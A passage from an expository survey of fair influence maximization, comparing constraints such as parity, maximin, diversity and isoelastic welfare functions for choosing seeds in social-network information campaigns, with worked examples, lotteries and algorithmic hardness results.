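Diversity no longer requires any seed in B. Its minimums are calculated without ties between groups, so B's minimum is still one person, and the five hubs already reach 1.5 people there on average. The constraint therefore doesn't change the plan, and seven members of B have no chance of being reached.

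Equality still requires a seed in B. Total reach is largest when that seed is one of the three members tied to the connected hub and the hub itself is not a seed. The seed informs the hub with probability 1/2, and the hub's seven spokes and two other friends in B each hear with probability 1/4. On average 1.5 people in B hear, the same as with five hubs, so B gains only what a seed receives, such as a training place. In A, 2.25 fewer people hear on average.

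A planner could do more for B without violating equality. Seeding the connected hub, three other hubs and a member of B who has no ties would reach 25 per cent of B and 45 per cent of A. Total reach would be 20.5, so a planner who maximizes total reach within the quotas would not choose this plan.

Equality and exact parity can now also be met together. Seeding the connected hub, another hub, one spoke from each of their stars and a member of B without ties reaches exactly 25 per cent of both groups. But total reach is only 12.5 people, because each spoke adds only half a person.

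Maximin and parity now lead to the same plan, and both groups do better than under either constraint in the original network. One seed can serve both groups, so A loses less when the plan helps B. The plan still violates diversity because it reaches 13.5 people in A, and diversity requires at least 18.

With three or more groups, ties between them can also make a gap harder to correct, because closing the gap between two groups may open one elsewhere. Rahmattalabi and colleagues give an example in which moving a seed from one group to another changes the reach of a third group, because the seeds have friends there. In the model used by Du and colleagues, seeds in a third group favour whichever of the other two has more ties to it.

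### When the constraints agree

On some networks, one plan can satisfy every constraint and also maximise total reach. Suppose group A keeps its five stars, group B is a single star of eight people, and there are six seeds. Seeding all six hubs gives each group its proportional number of seeds and reaches 56 per cent of both groups. Each group also does as well as it could alone with its own seeds. No plan has a larger total reach or a higher lowest share. The warning from Farnadi and colleagues therefore holds in general but not for every network.

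Part of this agreement arises because, when groups do not overlap, the lowest reach share of any group cannot exceed the network average. A plan that has the largest total reach and reaches the same share of every group must therefore satisfy both maximin and parity. It need not satisfy equality, because groups may need different numbers of seeds to reach the same share.

The effect of each constraint also depends on the budget. In the original network, with no ties between the groups, ten seeds are enough for all five hubs and five members of B. This plan has the largest total reach, 27.5 people, and is also the maximin plan, reaching 56 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B. With five seeds, equality and diversity kept B from getting nothing, but with ten they lower B's share, because they reserve eight of the seeds for A. The best plan under either constraint reaches 61 per cent of A and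 20 per cent of B, and total reach falls to 26.3.

The constraints are easiest to satisfy together when groups are well mixed. When Tsang and colleagues divided the artificial Californian networks by gender, the greedy algorithm did slightly better for the least-reached gender than the algorithm designed for maximin, and it came very close to meeting the diversity constraints. They attribute this to how well mixed the genders were, which left little unfairness to correct. When they grouped people in the same networks by both region and ethnicity, there was one group that the greedy algorithm did not reach in any run.

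## Which principles of social welfare each constraint breaks

When the constraints lead to different plans, a planner needs a basis for choosing one. Rahmattalabi and colleagues look for one in welfare economics, where researchers state principles that any reasonable ranking of outcomes should satisfy and check which rules comply. They use six principles and treat the reach share of a person's group as that person's benefit. In the examples below, all groups are the same size and the numbers are reach shares in per cent.

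| Principle | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A plan ranks higher if some group gets more and no group gets less. | 20 and 50 beats 20 and 40. |
| Symmetry | Swapping the groups' shares makes no difference. | 20 and 50 ties with 50 and 20. |
| Independence of unconcerned individuals | People who do equally well under both plans do not affect the ranking. | If 30, 40 and 10 beats 20, 45 and 10, then 30, 40 and 90 beats 20, 45 and 90. |
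| Affine invariance | Multiplying every share by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the ranking. | If 20 and 30 beats 10 and 45, then 25 and 35 beats 15 and 50. |
| Influence transfer | After one seed moves, the new plan ranks higher if less-reached groups gain at least as many people as better-reached groups lose. | 20 and 40 beats 10 and 45. |
| Utility gap reduction | After one seed moves, the new plan ranks higher if the gap narrows and total reach does not fall. | 20, 30 and 40 beats 10, 30 and 50. |

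Influence transfer adapts the economists Pigou and Dalton's principle that moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the two do not change places. A planner can move seeds but cannot move reach directly, so one group's gain rarely equals the other's loss, and a third group may change too. The adapted version adds up the people gained and lost group by group, from the least reached to the best reached. The new plan ranks higher if this running total never falls below zero, at least one group gains, and the order of the groups stays the same.

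### Which rules pass

The results below include plain maximization of total reach. They leave out equality, which governs seeds, while the principles compare only reach.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Symmetry | Independence | Affine invariance | Influence transfer | Gap reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parity | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approximate parity | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
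| Diversity | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Largest total reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Every constraint breaks at least three of the principles, and only exact parity satisfies gap reduction. Parity breaks monotonicity because it can level down, making one group worse off without helping the other, as in the network with two groups of 102 people.

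Parity's failure on independence is easier to defend. Suppose a planner can give group C a reach share of 12.5 or 25 per cent, and group D gets 12.5 per cent either way. Under exact parity, the planner gives C the lower share. If D gets 25 per cent either way, the planner gives C the higher share. C's share therefore depends on D's, even though the choice does not affect D. But anyone who thinks fairness is about how groups compare will want this dependence. The independence principle rules out their view by assumption, and *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) cautions that the principle demands more than it seems to and may not always be desirable.

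Maximin fails the same principle for a reason that is harder to defend. Suppose one plan reaches 30, 60 and 40 per cent of three equal-sized groups, and another reaches 30, 20 and 85 per cent. Maximin selects the first plan because its lowest share is 30 rather than 20. If the first group could get only 10 per cent under either plan, the lowest shares would tie and the planner would choose the second plan for its greater total reach, leaving the second group with 20 per cent instead of 60. The first group's share therefore affects how the other groups are treated, even though it is the same under both plans. Leximin avoids this because it breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest shares.

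Diversity can violate the influence transfer principle. In one counterexample, two groups of equal size have minimums of 25 and 55 per cent. One plan reaches 30 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, and another reaches 50 per cent of each. The second plan adds 20 points to the less-reached group and takes 10 from the other, but the planner must choose the first plan because the second leaves the better-connected group below its minimum. Whether this is a fault depends on whether that group is entitled to its 55 per cent. Diversity's failure on symmetry raises the same question, because two groups' minimums can differ only if their sizes or ties do.

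### Is the test fair to constraints?

The principles require a ranking of every pair of plans, but a constraint only separates allowed plans from forbidden ones. To test constraints against the principles, Rahmattalabi and colleagues turn each constraint into a function that equals total reach if a plan satisfies the constraint and minus infinity if it does not. Any two plans that violate the constraint therefore tie, however different they are.

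Some of the failures in the table come only from these ties. In the example that shows diversity failing independence, both groups have a minimum of 40 per cent, and a plan with shares of 50 and 50 beats one with 50 and 30. If the first group instead gets 35 per cent under both plans, both violate its minimum and tie. The planner never ranks the second plan above the first. A legal limit on lead in drinking water also does not rank two samples that both exceed it, and few people would call that a defect.

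The proofs also treat ties inconsistently. Shares of 10 and 50 per cent tie with shares of 20 and 40 per cent under exact parity because both violate it, even though the second gap is narrower. Exact parity still passes gap reduction because the proof requires only that the planner never prefer the wider gap, but a similar tie counts as a failure for approximate parity.

If a rule instead breaks a principle only when it ranks two plans in the wrong order, approximate parity satisfies gap reduction, because whenever the plan with the wider gap is within the tolerance, so is the other plan, whose total reach is at least as large. Diversity satisfies independence, and maximin satisfies influence transfer. Plain maximization satisfies all six principles, because the only two that favour less inequality, influence transfer and gap reduction, apply only when total reach does not fall. The number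 of principles a rule satisfies is therefore a poor measure of how fair it is.

The serious failures occur on either count. Parity can make every group worse off, and under maximin, how the planner treats everyone else can depend on a group it cannot help.

### A welfare function with one setting

As an alternative to constraints, Rahmattalabi and colleagues propose choosing the seeds that maximize a welfare function, which gives every plan a score:

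W_α = Σ |C| u_C^α / α, for α < 1 and α ≠ 0,

W_0 = Σ |C| ln u_C, for α = 0,

where u_C is the reach share of group C and the sum runs over all groups. Economists call these functions isoelastic. They give the same rankings as the family of averages that Fish and colleagues used for individuals, here applied to groups. At α = 1 the formula gives total reach. Below 1, an extra person counts for more in a group with a low reach share, so the function satisfies influence transfer. For any particular network and budget, a low enough α gives the leximin choice.

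The earlier network, with five stars (group A), ten isolated people (group B) and five seeds, shows the effect of α. Every seed in A is a hub.

| α | Seeds in A | Seeds in B | Reach share, A | Reach share, B | Total reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 5 | 0 | 56% | 0% | 22.5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 45% | 10% | 19 |
| −11.8 to −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 34% | 20% | 15.5 |
| Below −11.8 | 2 | 3 | 22.5% | 30% | 12 |

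The boundaries are approximate. The first row is the plan with the largest total reach, the second satisfies equality and diversity, and the last is the maximin plan. None of the constraints leads to the plan in the third row, which doubles B's share but reduces total reach by 3.5 people. At α = 0 the seeds are split in proportion to group size, which is always the best split when each seed within a group adds the same number of people and the groups have no ties to each other.

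The setting α determines how much reaching a person in one group counts relative to reaching a person in another. Reaching one more person in a group with reach share u adds about u^(α−1) to welfare, so one more person in a group at 10 per cent counts as much as 4^(1−α) people in a group at 40 per cent. That is two people at α = 0.5, four at α = 0, 16 at α = −1 and more than a million at α = −9, a value the researchers used when they simulated a campaign on landslide safety in Sitka, Alaska.

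According to Rahmattalabi and colleagues, these functions satisfy every principle except gap reduction. However, the functions satisfy only half of affine invariance. Multiplying every share by the same number does not change their rankings, but adding the same number to every share can. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) derives the family using only the multiplication half. *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (Maskin, 1978) proved that requiring both halves, along with the other standard principles and continuity, leaves only the plain sum, which is total reach. This is because, if raising everyone by 20 points can never change a ranking, an extra person must count the same however well a group is already doing.

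A poster campaign illustrates the difference. A planner using α = 0 has two groups of equal size and prefers informing 25 per cent of each to informing 10 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other. Posters then inform a random fifth of everyone who would otherwise miss out, and these people tell nobody else. The choice is now between 40 per cent of each group and 28 and 60 per cent, and the planner prefers the second. This seems reasonable, because the worst-reached group is no longer so far behind. Maskin also notes that affine invariance is too strong if there is a level of welfare below which misery outweighs everything else. The failure is therefore a weak objection to isoelastic functions, and an equally weak one to approximate parity and diversity, which fail in the same column.

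### Why no function passes all six

Ties between groups can make gap reduction conflict with the other principles. Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove this with a network of three groups of 100 people, in which every attempt to pass on the information succeeds and the planner has four seeds. One plan reaches 80 people in group A, 70 in B and 30 in C. Moving one seed from a star of ten people in B to a star of six people from A and four from C changes the numbers to 86, 60 and 34. Total reach is 180 either way, but the gap between the best-reached and least-reached groups grows from 50 points to 52. Gap reduction therefore favours the first plan, while every isoelastic function with α below 1 favours the second, which reaches more people in the group furthest behind.

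Adding a fourth group shows that gap reduction conflicts with independence whatever the welfare function. Suppose 50 of the fourth group's 100 members hear under both plans. The gap is still 50 points under the first plan and 52 under the second, so gap reduction favours the first. If all 100 members hear under both plans, the gaps become 70 and 66 points, so gap reduction favours the second. This switch violates independence because the fourth group does equally well under both plans, so no ranking can satisfy both principles on every network.

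Influence transfer and gap reduction can conflict only when moving one seed changes the reach of at least three groups. This cannot happen when groups have no ties to each other, because the move then affects only the group that loses the seed and the group that gains it. If the gap narrows and total reach does not fall, the seed must have gone to the less-reached group, and that group must have gained at least as many people as the other lost. The new plan is then also better under influence transfer, so a welfare function that satisfies influence transfer also satisfies gap reduction.

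The published proof assumes that the move does not change the order of the groups by reach share, which matters when groups differ in size. Suppose a group of 90 and a group of 10 have no ties to each other, and moving a seed reaches nine more people in the large group and nine fewer in the small one. The share reached rises from 40 to 50 per cent in the large group and falls from 100 to 10 per cent in the small one. Total reach stays at 46 people and the gap narrows from 60 points to 40, so gap reduction favours the move. A planner using α = 0 rejects it, because the small group would fall far below where the large one started. The result for unconnected groups therefore needs a condition, such as equal group sizes or a move that does not lift the gaining group above the losing one.

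### What choosing α leaves open

Rahmattalabi and colleagues suggest trying several values of α and keeping the largest one whose gap between groups is acceptable. The planner still has to decide how large a gap to accept, as with approximate parity. Unlike parity, the method cannot level down, because a plan that gave some group more and no group less would score higher. Planners can also see several plans before choosing one. Because the function is submodular, the greedy algorithm applies, and Rui, Wang and colleagues (2023) could develop a faster method for large networks in *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization*.

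But lowering α can widen the gap. In the earlier example with blue, black and white people, any α of zero or below selects the maximin seed, which leaves a wider gap than the seed with the largest total reach.

A planner also needs a reason for the value of α, and a common one does not suit the spread of information. Heidari and colleagues apply the same functions to predictions such as salaries and appeal to a veil of ignorance. A person who dislikes risk and does not know which salary they will get will want to avoid the worst ones. But a person either hears a message or does not, so however much they dislike risk, they will want the best chance of hearing it. As in Harsanyi's argument, the seeds with the largest total reach give them that chance. An α below 1 therefore needs a different defence, such as a claim that groups should not fall far behind one another.

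α also does not reflect what the information is worth to each group. A planner who scores plans only by the share of each group reached assumes that the information is worth the same to everyone. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) applies the same family of welfare functions to decisions such as job interviews and mortgages, but gives each person a starting level of welfare and a gain from being selected. In this model, greater aversion to inequality raises the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. The groups' rates are equal only at the value of α where the last person selected from each group adds the same amount of welfare, and above that value the disadvantaged group has the higher rate. If selection would harm a third of that group, for instance through a mortgage they cannot repay, its rate never rises above two thirds.

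When α is zero or negative, any plan that misses a group entirely scores minus infinity. With 16 unconnected groups and 15 seeds, every plan misses at least one group, so all plans tie. The all-or-nothing version of the constraints has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues note that adding a constant to everyone's benefit avoids undefined scores, but the size of the constant can then decide the result. With two groups of equal size and α = 0, adding one percentage point makes shares of 0 and 50 per cent better than shares of 2 and 15, while adding a tenth of a point reverses the order.

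Fang and colleagues object that welfare functions favour well-connected groups. On their karate-club network, the least connected group had 12 per cent of the exposure to a rumour. It got 9 per cent of the protection under a welfare function and 13 per cent under parity. That result depends on α, since a low enough α leads to the leximin plan, and maximin gave the same group 20 per cent. Their own method for approaching parity uses a function of the same shape, but applies it to each group's share of the total protection instead of its level of protection. The score is then highest when those shares match the groups' shares of exposure, however little protection there is in total.

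The isoelastic family is only one option. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) also describes Kolm functions, whose rankings stay the same when every benefit rises by the same amount, and Gini functions, which weight people by their rank. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), which deals with decisions such as who gets a ventilator, proposes functions that are close to maximin when overall welfare is low and become less averse to inequality as welfare rises.

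## Fair on average or fair each time

A reach share is an average over many possible cascades, but a planner usually runs a campaign only once. Groups with equal reach shares can therefore get very different results in that one run. Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues, in *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport*, illustrate this with processes in which each group has a reach share of 50 per cent, but every run reaches either a whole group or none of it.

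| Process | Nobody hears | Everyone hears | Only group 1 hears | Only group 2 hears | Mutual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 50% of runs | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Either-or | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Parity, maximin, diversity and the isoelastic welfare functions are all computed from reach shares, so a planner using any of them must treat these processes alike. Every process in the table satisfies exact parity, even though each run of the either-or process reaches no one in one of the groups.

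### Scoring every run

The last column gives what Chowdhary and colleagues call mutual fairness. If a run reaches a fraction x₁ of one group and x₂ of the other, its score is 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, and mutual fairness is the average score over all runs. In the independent process, half the runs have no gap between the groups and score 1, while the other half have the widest possible gap and score 0, so mutual fairness is 0.5.

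Mutual fairness can never exceed 1 minus the gap between the groups' average reach shares, because runs that favour opposite groups cancel out in the averages but not in the average gap. In the six-person network with p = 1/2, Ana and Eve came closest to parity of any pair of seeds, with average reach shares of 69 and 75 per cent for the two groups. The gap within a single run averages 27 points, however, so mutual fairness is 0.73.

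Chance matters so much here because the groups have only four and two members. Du and colleagues prove that in their model, with two equal groups and fixed tie probabilities, chance adds only a limited amount to the average gap, however large the network grows. But in that model, benefits reach no further than a seed's friends. In a cascade, if the only route into a group fails once, the information can fail to reach any of its members.

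### What optimal transport adds

Each run can be plotted as a point in a square, with the share of one group reached on each axis. Runs that reach both groups equally lie on the diagonal, and a process gives a probability distribution over the square. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement of probability. Chowdhary and colleagues count only the distance moved across the diagonal, because moves along it change both shares equally. A run at (x₁, x₂) lies |x₁ − x₂|/√2 from the diagonal. They calculate the average distance needed to move all the probability to the corner where everyone hears, multiply it by √2 and subtract the result from 1.

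Everything moves to one point, so there is only one way to move it, and a planner can compute mutual fairness as the simple average of the gaps without solving a transport problem. Optimal transport theory still provides a distance between any two processes, and it extends the measure to more groups by using the distance from the line on which all shares are equal.

Because movement along the diagonal is free, a campaign that never reaches anyone also scores 1. Chowdhary and colleagues therefore add a weight β between 0 and 1. For β of at least 1/2, a run scores

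1 − β|x₁ − x₂| − (1 − β)(2 − x₁ − x₂).

At β = 1, this is mutual fairness. At β = 1/2, it simplifies to the lower of the two shares, so the planner maximizes the average of each run's lower share. Above 1/2, levelling down is a problem again, because raising the leading group's share lowers the score. At β = 0.8, a run that reaches nobody scores 0.6, while one that reaches 50 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the other scores 0.56.

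### Searching for seeds that score well

Chowdhary and colleagues look for good seeds by random search, starting from the greedy algorithm's seeds or from the best-connected people. In each round, the program simulates cascades from the current seeds and draws new candidates from the people reached. After each draw, it rules out people whom the new candidate would reach within a few steps, so that the seeds serve different parts of the network. It then scores the current and new sets on 1,000 simulated cascades. A better set always replaces the current one, and a slightly worse one usually does too, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. After 500 to 1,000 rounds, the program returns the best set it has found. This set depends on the starting seeds and is not guaranteed to be close to the best possible.

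The researchers ran the search on ten networks, from a village of 90 people to more than half a million Instagram users. They report that the search nearly always gave the highest mutual fairness, though the average of the two groups' reach shares was generally slightly lower. Each cell below shows values before and after the search. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the lower of the two groups' shares in each run, averaged over all runs.

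| Network and starting seeds | Average of the reach shares | Mutual fairness | Lower share in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,281 physics papers linked by citations, greedy | 31.8% → 25.0% | 0.898 → 0.945 | 27% → 22% |
| The same papers, best-connected | 17.3% → 24.0% | 0.803 → 0.940 | 7% → 21% |
| Artificial Californian network, greedy | 30.0% → 24.1% | 0.926 → 0.951 | 26% → 22% |
| High school with p = 0.5, best-connected | 83% → 88% | 0.94 → 0.96 | 80% → 86% |

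Every measure improved in the high school, and among the physics papers when the search started from the best-connected ones. In the two rows where the search started from the greedy algorithm, it cut average reach by about a fifth. The lower share also fell, so the gap narrowed only because the group that was ahead lost more.

An older method for equalising reach shares did worse than the greedy algorithm on the citation network, with an average reach share of 17 per cent and mutual fairness of 0.868. In the village, where the groups were speakers of Telugu and Kannada, the gap between the reach shares narrowed somewhat as p rose from 0 to 0.5, but mutual fairness fell markedly. In a school of 1,997 students with many ties between groups, nearly every run with p = 0.5 and ten seeds ended the same way, so scoring each run gave no extra information.

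Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that their search helps most when 5 to 30 per cent of ties link the two groups. They argue that when fewer ties do, seeds chosen for total reach already come from both groups, and when more do, information passes between the groups anyway. The table fits this pattern only loosely, since the search raised mutual fairness more on the citation network, where 6 per cent of ties link the groups, than on the Californian one, where 19 per cent do.

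### Drawing seeds by lot

Mutual fairness penalises the effects of chance, but a planner can also use chance deliberately. In their paper on maximin, Becker and colleagues let the planner choose the seeds by lottery. They cite an example from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), in which a parent has two children and one treat that they cannot share. One child must go without, but a coin toss gives both the same chance of getting it.

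The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case against Harsanyi's utilitarianism. If it makes no difference which of two people gets a good, a theory based only on outcomes gives no reason to toss a coin. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend the toss by suggesting that chances have diminishing value. A 50% chance of the treat would then be worth more than half as much as the treat itself, so giving two people a 50% chance each would be worth more than giving one of them the treat for certain.

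One objection is that the parent faces the same choice again once the coin has landed. If tossing was better than giving the treat to one child, tossing again should be better too, and the parent would never stop. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a choice need not depend only on what can still happen, and the child who lost has already had a fair chance. A planner should stick to the draw for the same reason, since redrawing whenever the result looks bad changes everyone's chances.

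### Before and after the draw

A planner who draws seeds by lot can judge fairness at several points.

| Time of the check | What is still uncertain | What the planner compares |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | The seeds and the cascade | Reach shares averaged over possible draws |
| After the draw | The cascade | Reach shares for the chosen seeds |
| After the cascade | Nothing | The shares actually reached |

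Economists call the view before the draw *ex ante* and the view after it *ex post*. In the papers by Becker and colleagues, "ex post" still refers to an average over cascades, not the result of a single run. Mutual fairness scores each run and then averages the scores.

Suppose two people have a tie that passes information on with probability 1/2, and the planner has one seed. The person who is not the seed hears the information with probability 1/2. If a coin toss decides who is the seed, each person's chance of hearing it is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 before the toss. The lottery therefore raises the lowest chance from 1/2 to 3/4 before the toss, but the person who isn't chosen still has a chance of 1/2 afterward.

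The experiments by Becker and colleagues show the same split on a larger scale. They used two co-authorship networks of physicists, with one group for every ten people and up to 100 seeds. Once the seeds were drawn, every method left at least one group with no chance of being reached. Before the draw, their lottery gave even the worst-off group a clearly positive chance, more than twice what it had when everyone was equally likely to be a seed. With only ten groups, the seed sets drawn by the lottery also served the worst-off group better than those chosen by the other methods. On the artificial Californian networks grouped by gender, the worst-off group's chance was almost the same before and after the draw. A lottery therefore gives its largest apparent gains when there are too few seeds to serve every group.

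### How a lottery makes parity possible

Exact parity was impossible for two people with one seed and a tie that passes the message on with probability 3/4. Choosing the seed by coin toss achieves parity, because each person then hears the message with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8.

Now suppose that the information can pass only from one of them, Max, to the other, Nia. Choosing whom to seed by a fair coin would favour Nia, who can hear from either the planner or Max. If the planner instead seeds Max with probability 0.8 and Nia otherwise, Max hears with probability 0.8, and Nia hears with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, which is also 0.8.

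In their paper on parity, Becker and colleagues draw each person independently, with probability 2/3 for Max and 1/3 for Nia. Each then hears with probability 2/3. This is lower than 0.8 because independent draws sometimes pick both people, which wastes a seed, and sometimes pick nobody. Drawing a whole seed set at once avoids this, because the planner can decide which people are seeds together.

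For maximin, independent draws can always achieve a lowest reach share at least 63 per cent as high as the best that a lottery over whole sets can achieve. Parity has no such guarantee. Suppose two people can each inform the same N others with certainty, nobody can inform those two, each person is their own group, and the budget is one seed on average. A lottery that seeds both people or nobody, each with probability 1/2, gives everyone a 1/2 chance of hearing. Independent draws cannot achieve parity unless they seed nobody, because if each of the two is a seed with probability ρ > 0, the others hear with probability at least ρ(2 − ρ), which is greater than ρ.

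This lottery meets the budget only on average, since it picks two seeds half of the time and none otherwise. That might suit an advertiser with many campaigns, but a drop-in centre with 15 training places cannot train 30 people when the lottery selects that many. For maximin, Becker and colleagues prove the same kind of results when every set must have exactly k seeds.

In their parity experiments on an email network of 1,133 people, one lottery left a gap of 0.8 points between groups, about a fifth of the greedy algorithm's gap. But they measured the lottery's gap before the draw and compared it with the gap for a fixed set of seeds, so the result does not show that the sets drawn were any more equal.

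### When a lottery is enough

Lotteries suit indivisible places, especially when every possible result is close to fair. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020) points out that giving all the goods to one random person is fair before the draw but very unequal after it. *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization* (2026) gives a better lottery for two people and 11 identical goods, in which chance decides only who gets six and who gets five.

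The same idea solves the rounding problem at the drop-in centre. Groups of 10, 20 and 35 are entitled to 2 4/13, 4 8/13 and 8 1/13 of the 15 places. The planner can give them 2, 4 and 8 places and draw lots for the last one, with chances of 4/13, 8/13 and 1/13. Each group's expected number of places then equals its proportional share, and its actual number always differs from that share by less than one place.

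Repeated campaigns are another good case, because a group that loses one draw may win the next, but luck can take a long time to even out. If a coin decides which of two groups to favour in each of 12 monthly campaigns, there is about a one in seven chance that one of them wins at most three times. Taking turns gives each group exactly six wins. Neither method helps people who leave the network before their group is favoured.

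For a single urgent warning, such as one about a contaminated batch of drugs, a plan that reaches both groups is better than a lottery between plans that each reach only one. Suppose the first plan reaches 40 per cent of each group, while the lottery chooses with equal odds between reaching 80 per cent of the first group and none of the second, or the reverse. Everyone has a 40 per cent chance of hearing the warning either way. But once the lottery is drawn, the planner knows which group will hear nothing and still has time to act, and no later campaign can make up for an overdose. If the planner has only one seed and there are no ties between the groups, a coin toss is fairer than always choosing the same group, but the group that loses still needs a warning by some other route.

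Mutual fairness is a poor guide for such warnings too. The joint process scores 1 even though nobody hears the warning in half of its runs. The either-or process always warns one group but scores 0, and a planner whose main fear is that nobody will be warned would choose it. The low score makes more sense for ten job vacancies, because in every run one group would get all ten jobs.

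## How seeds that satisfy a constraint are found

A planner can simulate cascades to estimate how well a given set of seeds serves each group. Finding a good set is harder, because even the network of a drop-in centre has trillions of possible sets. The greedy algorithm guarantees about 63 per cent of the best possible total reach, but the proof depends on diminishing returns, which most fairness constraints do not preserve.

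### How maximin loses diminishing returns

Tsang and colleagues prove that the lowest reach share among groups does not have diminishing returns, using an example of four people with no ties. Here they are named Xena and Abe, who form one group, and Bea and Carl, who form the other. If Abe and Bea are seeds, half of each group hears the message. Adding Xena leaves the lowest share at 50 per cent, because Carl still hears nothing. If Abe, Bea and Carl are seeds, the lowest share is also 50 per cent, but adding Xena raises it to 100. Xena therefore adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one, which diminishing returns would rule out.

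Diversity fails in the same network if any plan that breaks a constraint scores zero. With a budget of four, each group's proportional share is two seeds, so only a plan that seeds everyone meets both minimums. The score stays at zero for the first three seeds and jumps to four with the last, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing among early seeds.

A planner can still repeatedly add whoever raises the lowest reach share most, but the result may be very poor. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, p = 1/2 and the budget is two seeds. Each group has a central person tied to 98 others in the group. The remaining person in the first group, Omar, is tied only to Pia, the remaining person in the second. Seeding both central people reaches 50 per cent of each group. But seeding one central person alone leaves the other group at zero, while seeding Omar alone reaches 1 per cent of his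 group and 0.5 per cent of Pia's. The planner therefore starts with Omar or Pia, and no second seed can then raise the lowest share above 1 per cent.

### Why quotas are easier

Equality limits which people the planner may choose as seeds but doesn't change the objective, total reach. Total reach still has diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm can repeatedly add the person who raises it most from the groups whose quotas aren't full. This always achieves at least half of the best total reach possible under the same quotas, a guarantee that dates from 1978.

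The greedy plan has at least half the reach of the best plan. Both plans fill the same quotas, so we can pair each greedy seed with a seed from the best plan in the same group. When the algorithm chose a greedy seed, its partner was either available or already a seed, so the greedy seed added at least as much reach as the partner would have. By diminishing returns, the partner would add no more than that to the finished greedy plan. Adding all the partners would therefore at most double the greedy plan's reach, and the enlarged plan would reach at least as many people as the best plan because it contains all of that plan's seeds.

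The greedy algorithm can come close to this lower limit. Suppose information passes in one direction only, every attempt succeeds, and each of two groups gets one seed. In the first group, Ada can inform 100 people and Lee can inform 101 others. In the second group, only Bo can inform anyone, and he informs 100 of the people Lee does. The algorithm picks Lee, then Bo, and reaches 103 people, while Ada and Bo would reach 202. A later, more complex method, which gives people fractions of a seed and then rounds them, restores the full 63 per cent guarantee.

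Equality loses diminishing returns only if the planner builds the quota into the score, which is unnecessary, though Farnadi and colleagues state that it loses them like the other constraints. In the model of Du and colleagues, where benefits stop at a seed's friends and add up, filling each quota with the best-connected people gives exactly the largest total the quotas allow.

### How hard the other constraints are

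Fish and colleagues proved that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result for the individual version of maximin, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Suppose again that information passes in one direction and every attempt succeeds. With each person as a group, the lowest reach share is 100 per cent if the seeds reach everybody and zero if they miss anyone. A method that guaranteed even 1 per cent of the best result would therefore have to find k seeds that reach everybody whenever such seeds exist. Finding such seeds is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

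The same obstacle arises for larger groups once their number grows in proportion to the number of seeds. With a few groups and many seeds, maximin is much easier, and guarantees close to 63 per cent are possible. No efficient method can guarantee more than that. Fairness does not cause this limit, since Becker and colleagues proved it with only one group, for seeds that a planner draws independently at random.

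Finding good seeds under parity is hard even with two groups. Becker and colleagues construct a network in which any seed in the second group reaches a large block of that group. The planner must then reach enough of the first group to keep it from falling too far behind, and can do so only if a few seeds can inform everyone on a list. Finding those seeds is again the set cover problem. If none exist, the only plan within the tolerance is to seed nobody. An algorithm with any guarantee would therefore have to determine whether such seeds exist.

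The result holds for every tolerance below 100 percentage points, and also when the tolerance is a ratio. It concerns the worst case, so a planner may still find good plans on ordinary networks. Choosing seeds by lottery also helps. If seeds are drawn independently, a linear program achieves at least 63 per cent of the best total reach, apart from sampling error, and the expected share of each group reached is at least 63 per cent of any other group's.

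### One target per group

Tsang and colleagues replace the single score for maximin with a separate target for each group:

1. Set the same target W for every group's reach share.
2. Look for k seeds that bring each group to at least about 63 per cent of W.
3. Raise or lower W, depending on the result, and repeat.

This works because each group's reach has diminishing returns, even though the lowest reach among the groups does not. If step 2 fails, no set of seeds can meet W in full. For diversity, the targets are the groups' minimums plus a target for total reach, and the search raises only the total-reach target.

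Step 2 is the difficult part. The algorithm first selects as a seed anyone who alone would deliver a sizeable part of some group's target. It then gives everyone else a fraction between 0 and 1, the probability of being a seed. All the fractions start at zero and rise in many small steps until they use up the budget. Each step has to help every group that is still below its target. To find such a step, the algorithm simulates a game in which one player puts more weight on the groups that are gaining least and the other raises the fractions of people who would help those groups. Finally, it rounds the fractions to whole seeds.

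An earlier algorithm had the same 63 per cent guarantee, but its running time grew with the eighth power of the network's size, so doubling the network multiplied the time by 256. A faster successor guaranteed only about 40 per cent. Tsang and colleagues' algorithm has the 63 per cent guarantee and a practical running time.

Their guarantee approaches 63 per cent of each target only when there are far more seeds than groups. With two groups and 15 seeds, the formula in their theorem guarantees at most about 12 per cent of each target, before subtracting a further small error. Guaranteeing half would take more than 8,000 seeds. The case for using the method at a drop-in centre therefore depends on experiments.

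In those experiments, the algorithm for diversity constraints cut the average shortfall from the minimums on the homeless-youth networks by 55 to 65 per cent compared with the greedy algorithm. Some shortfall remained, which is consistent with the theorem, because a group that gets 63 per cent of its minimum counts as a success. A planner who has promised the groups their minimums should therefore check the final seeds with new simulations.

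### Constraints as linear inequalities

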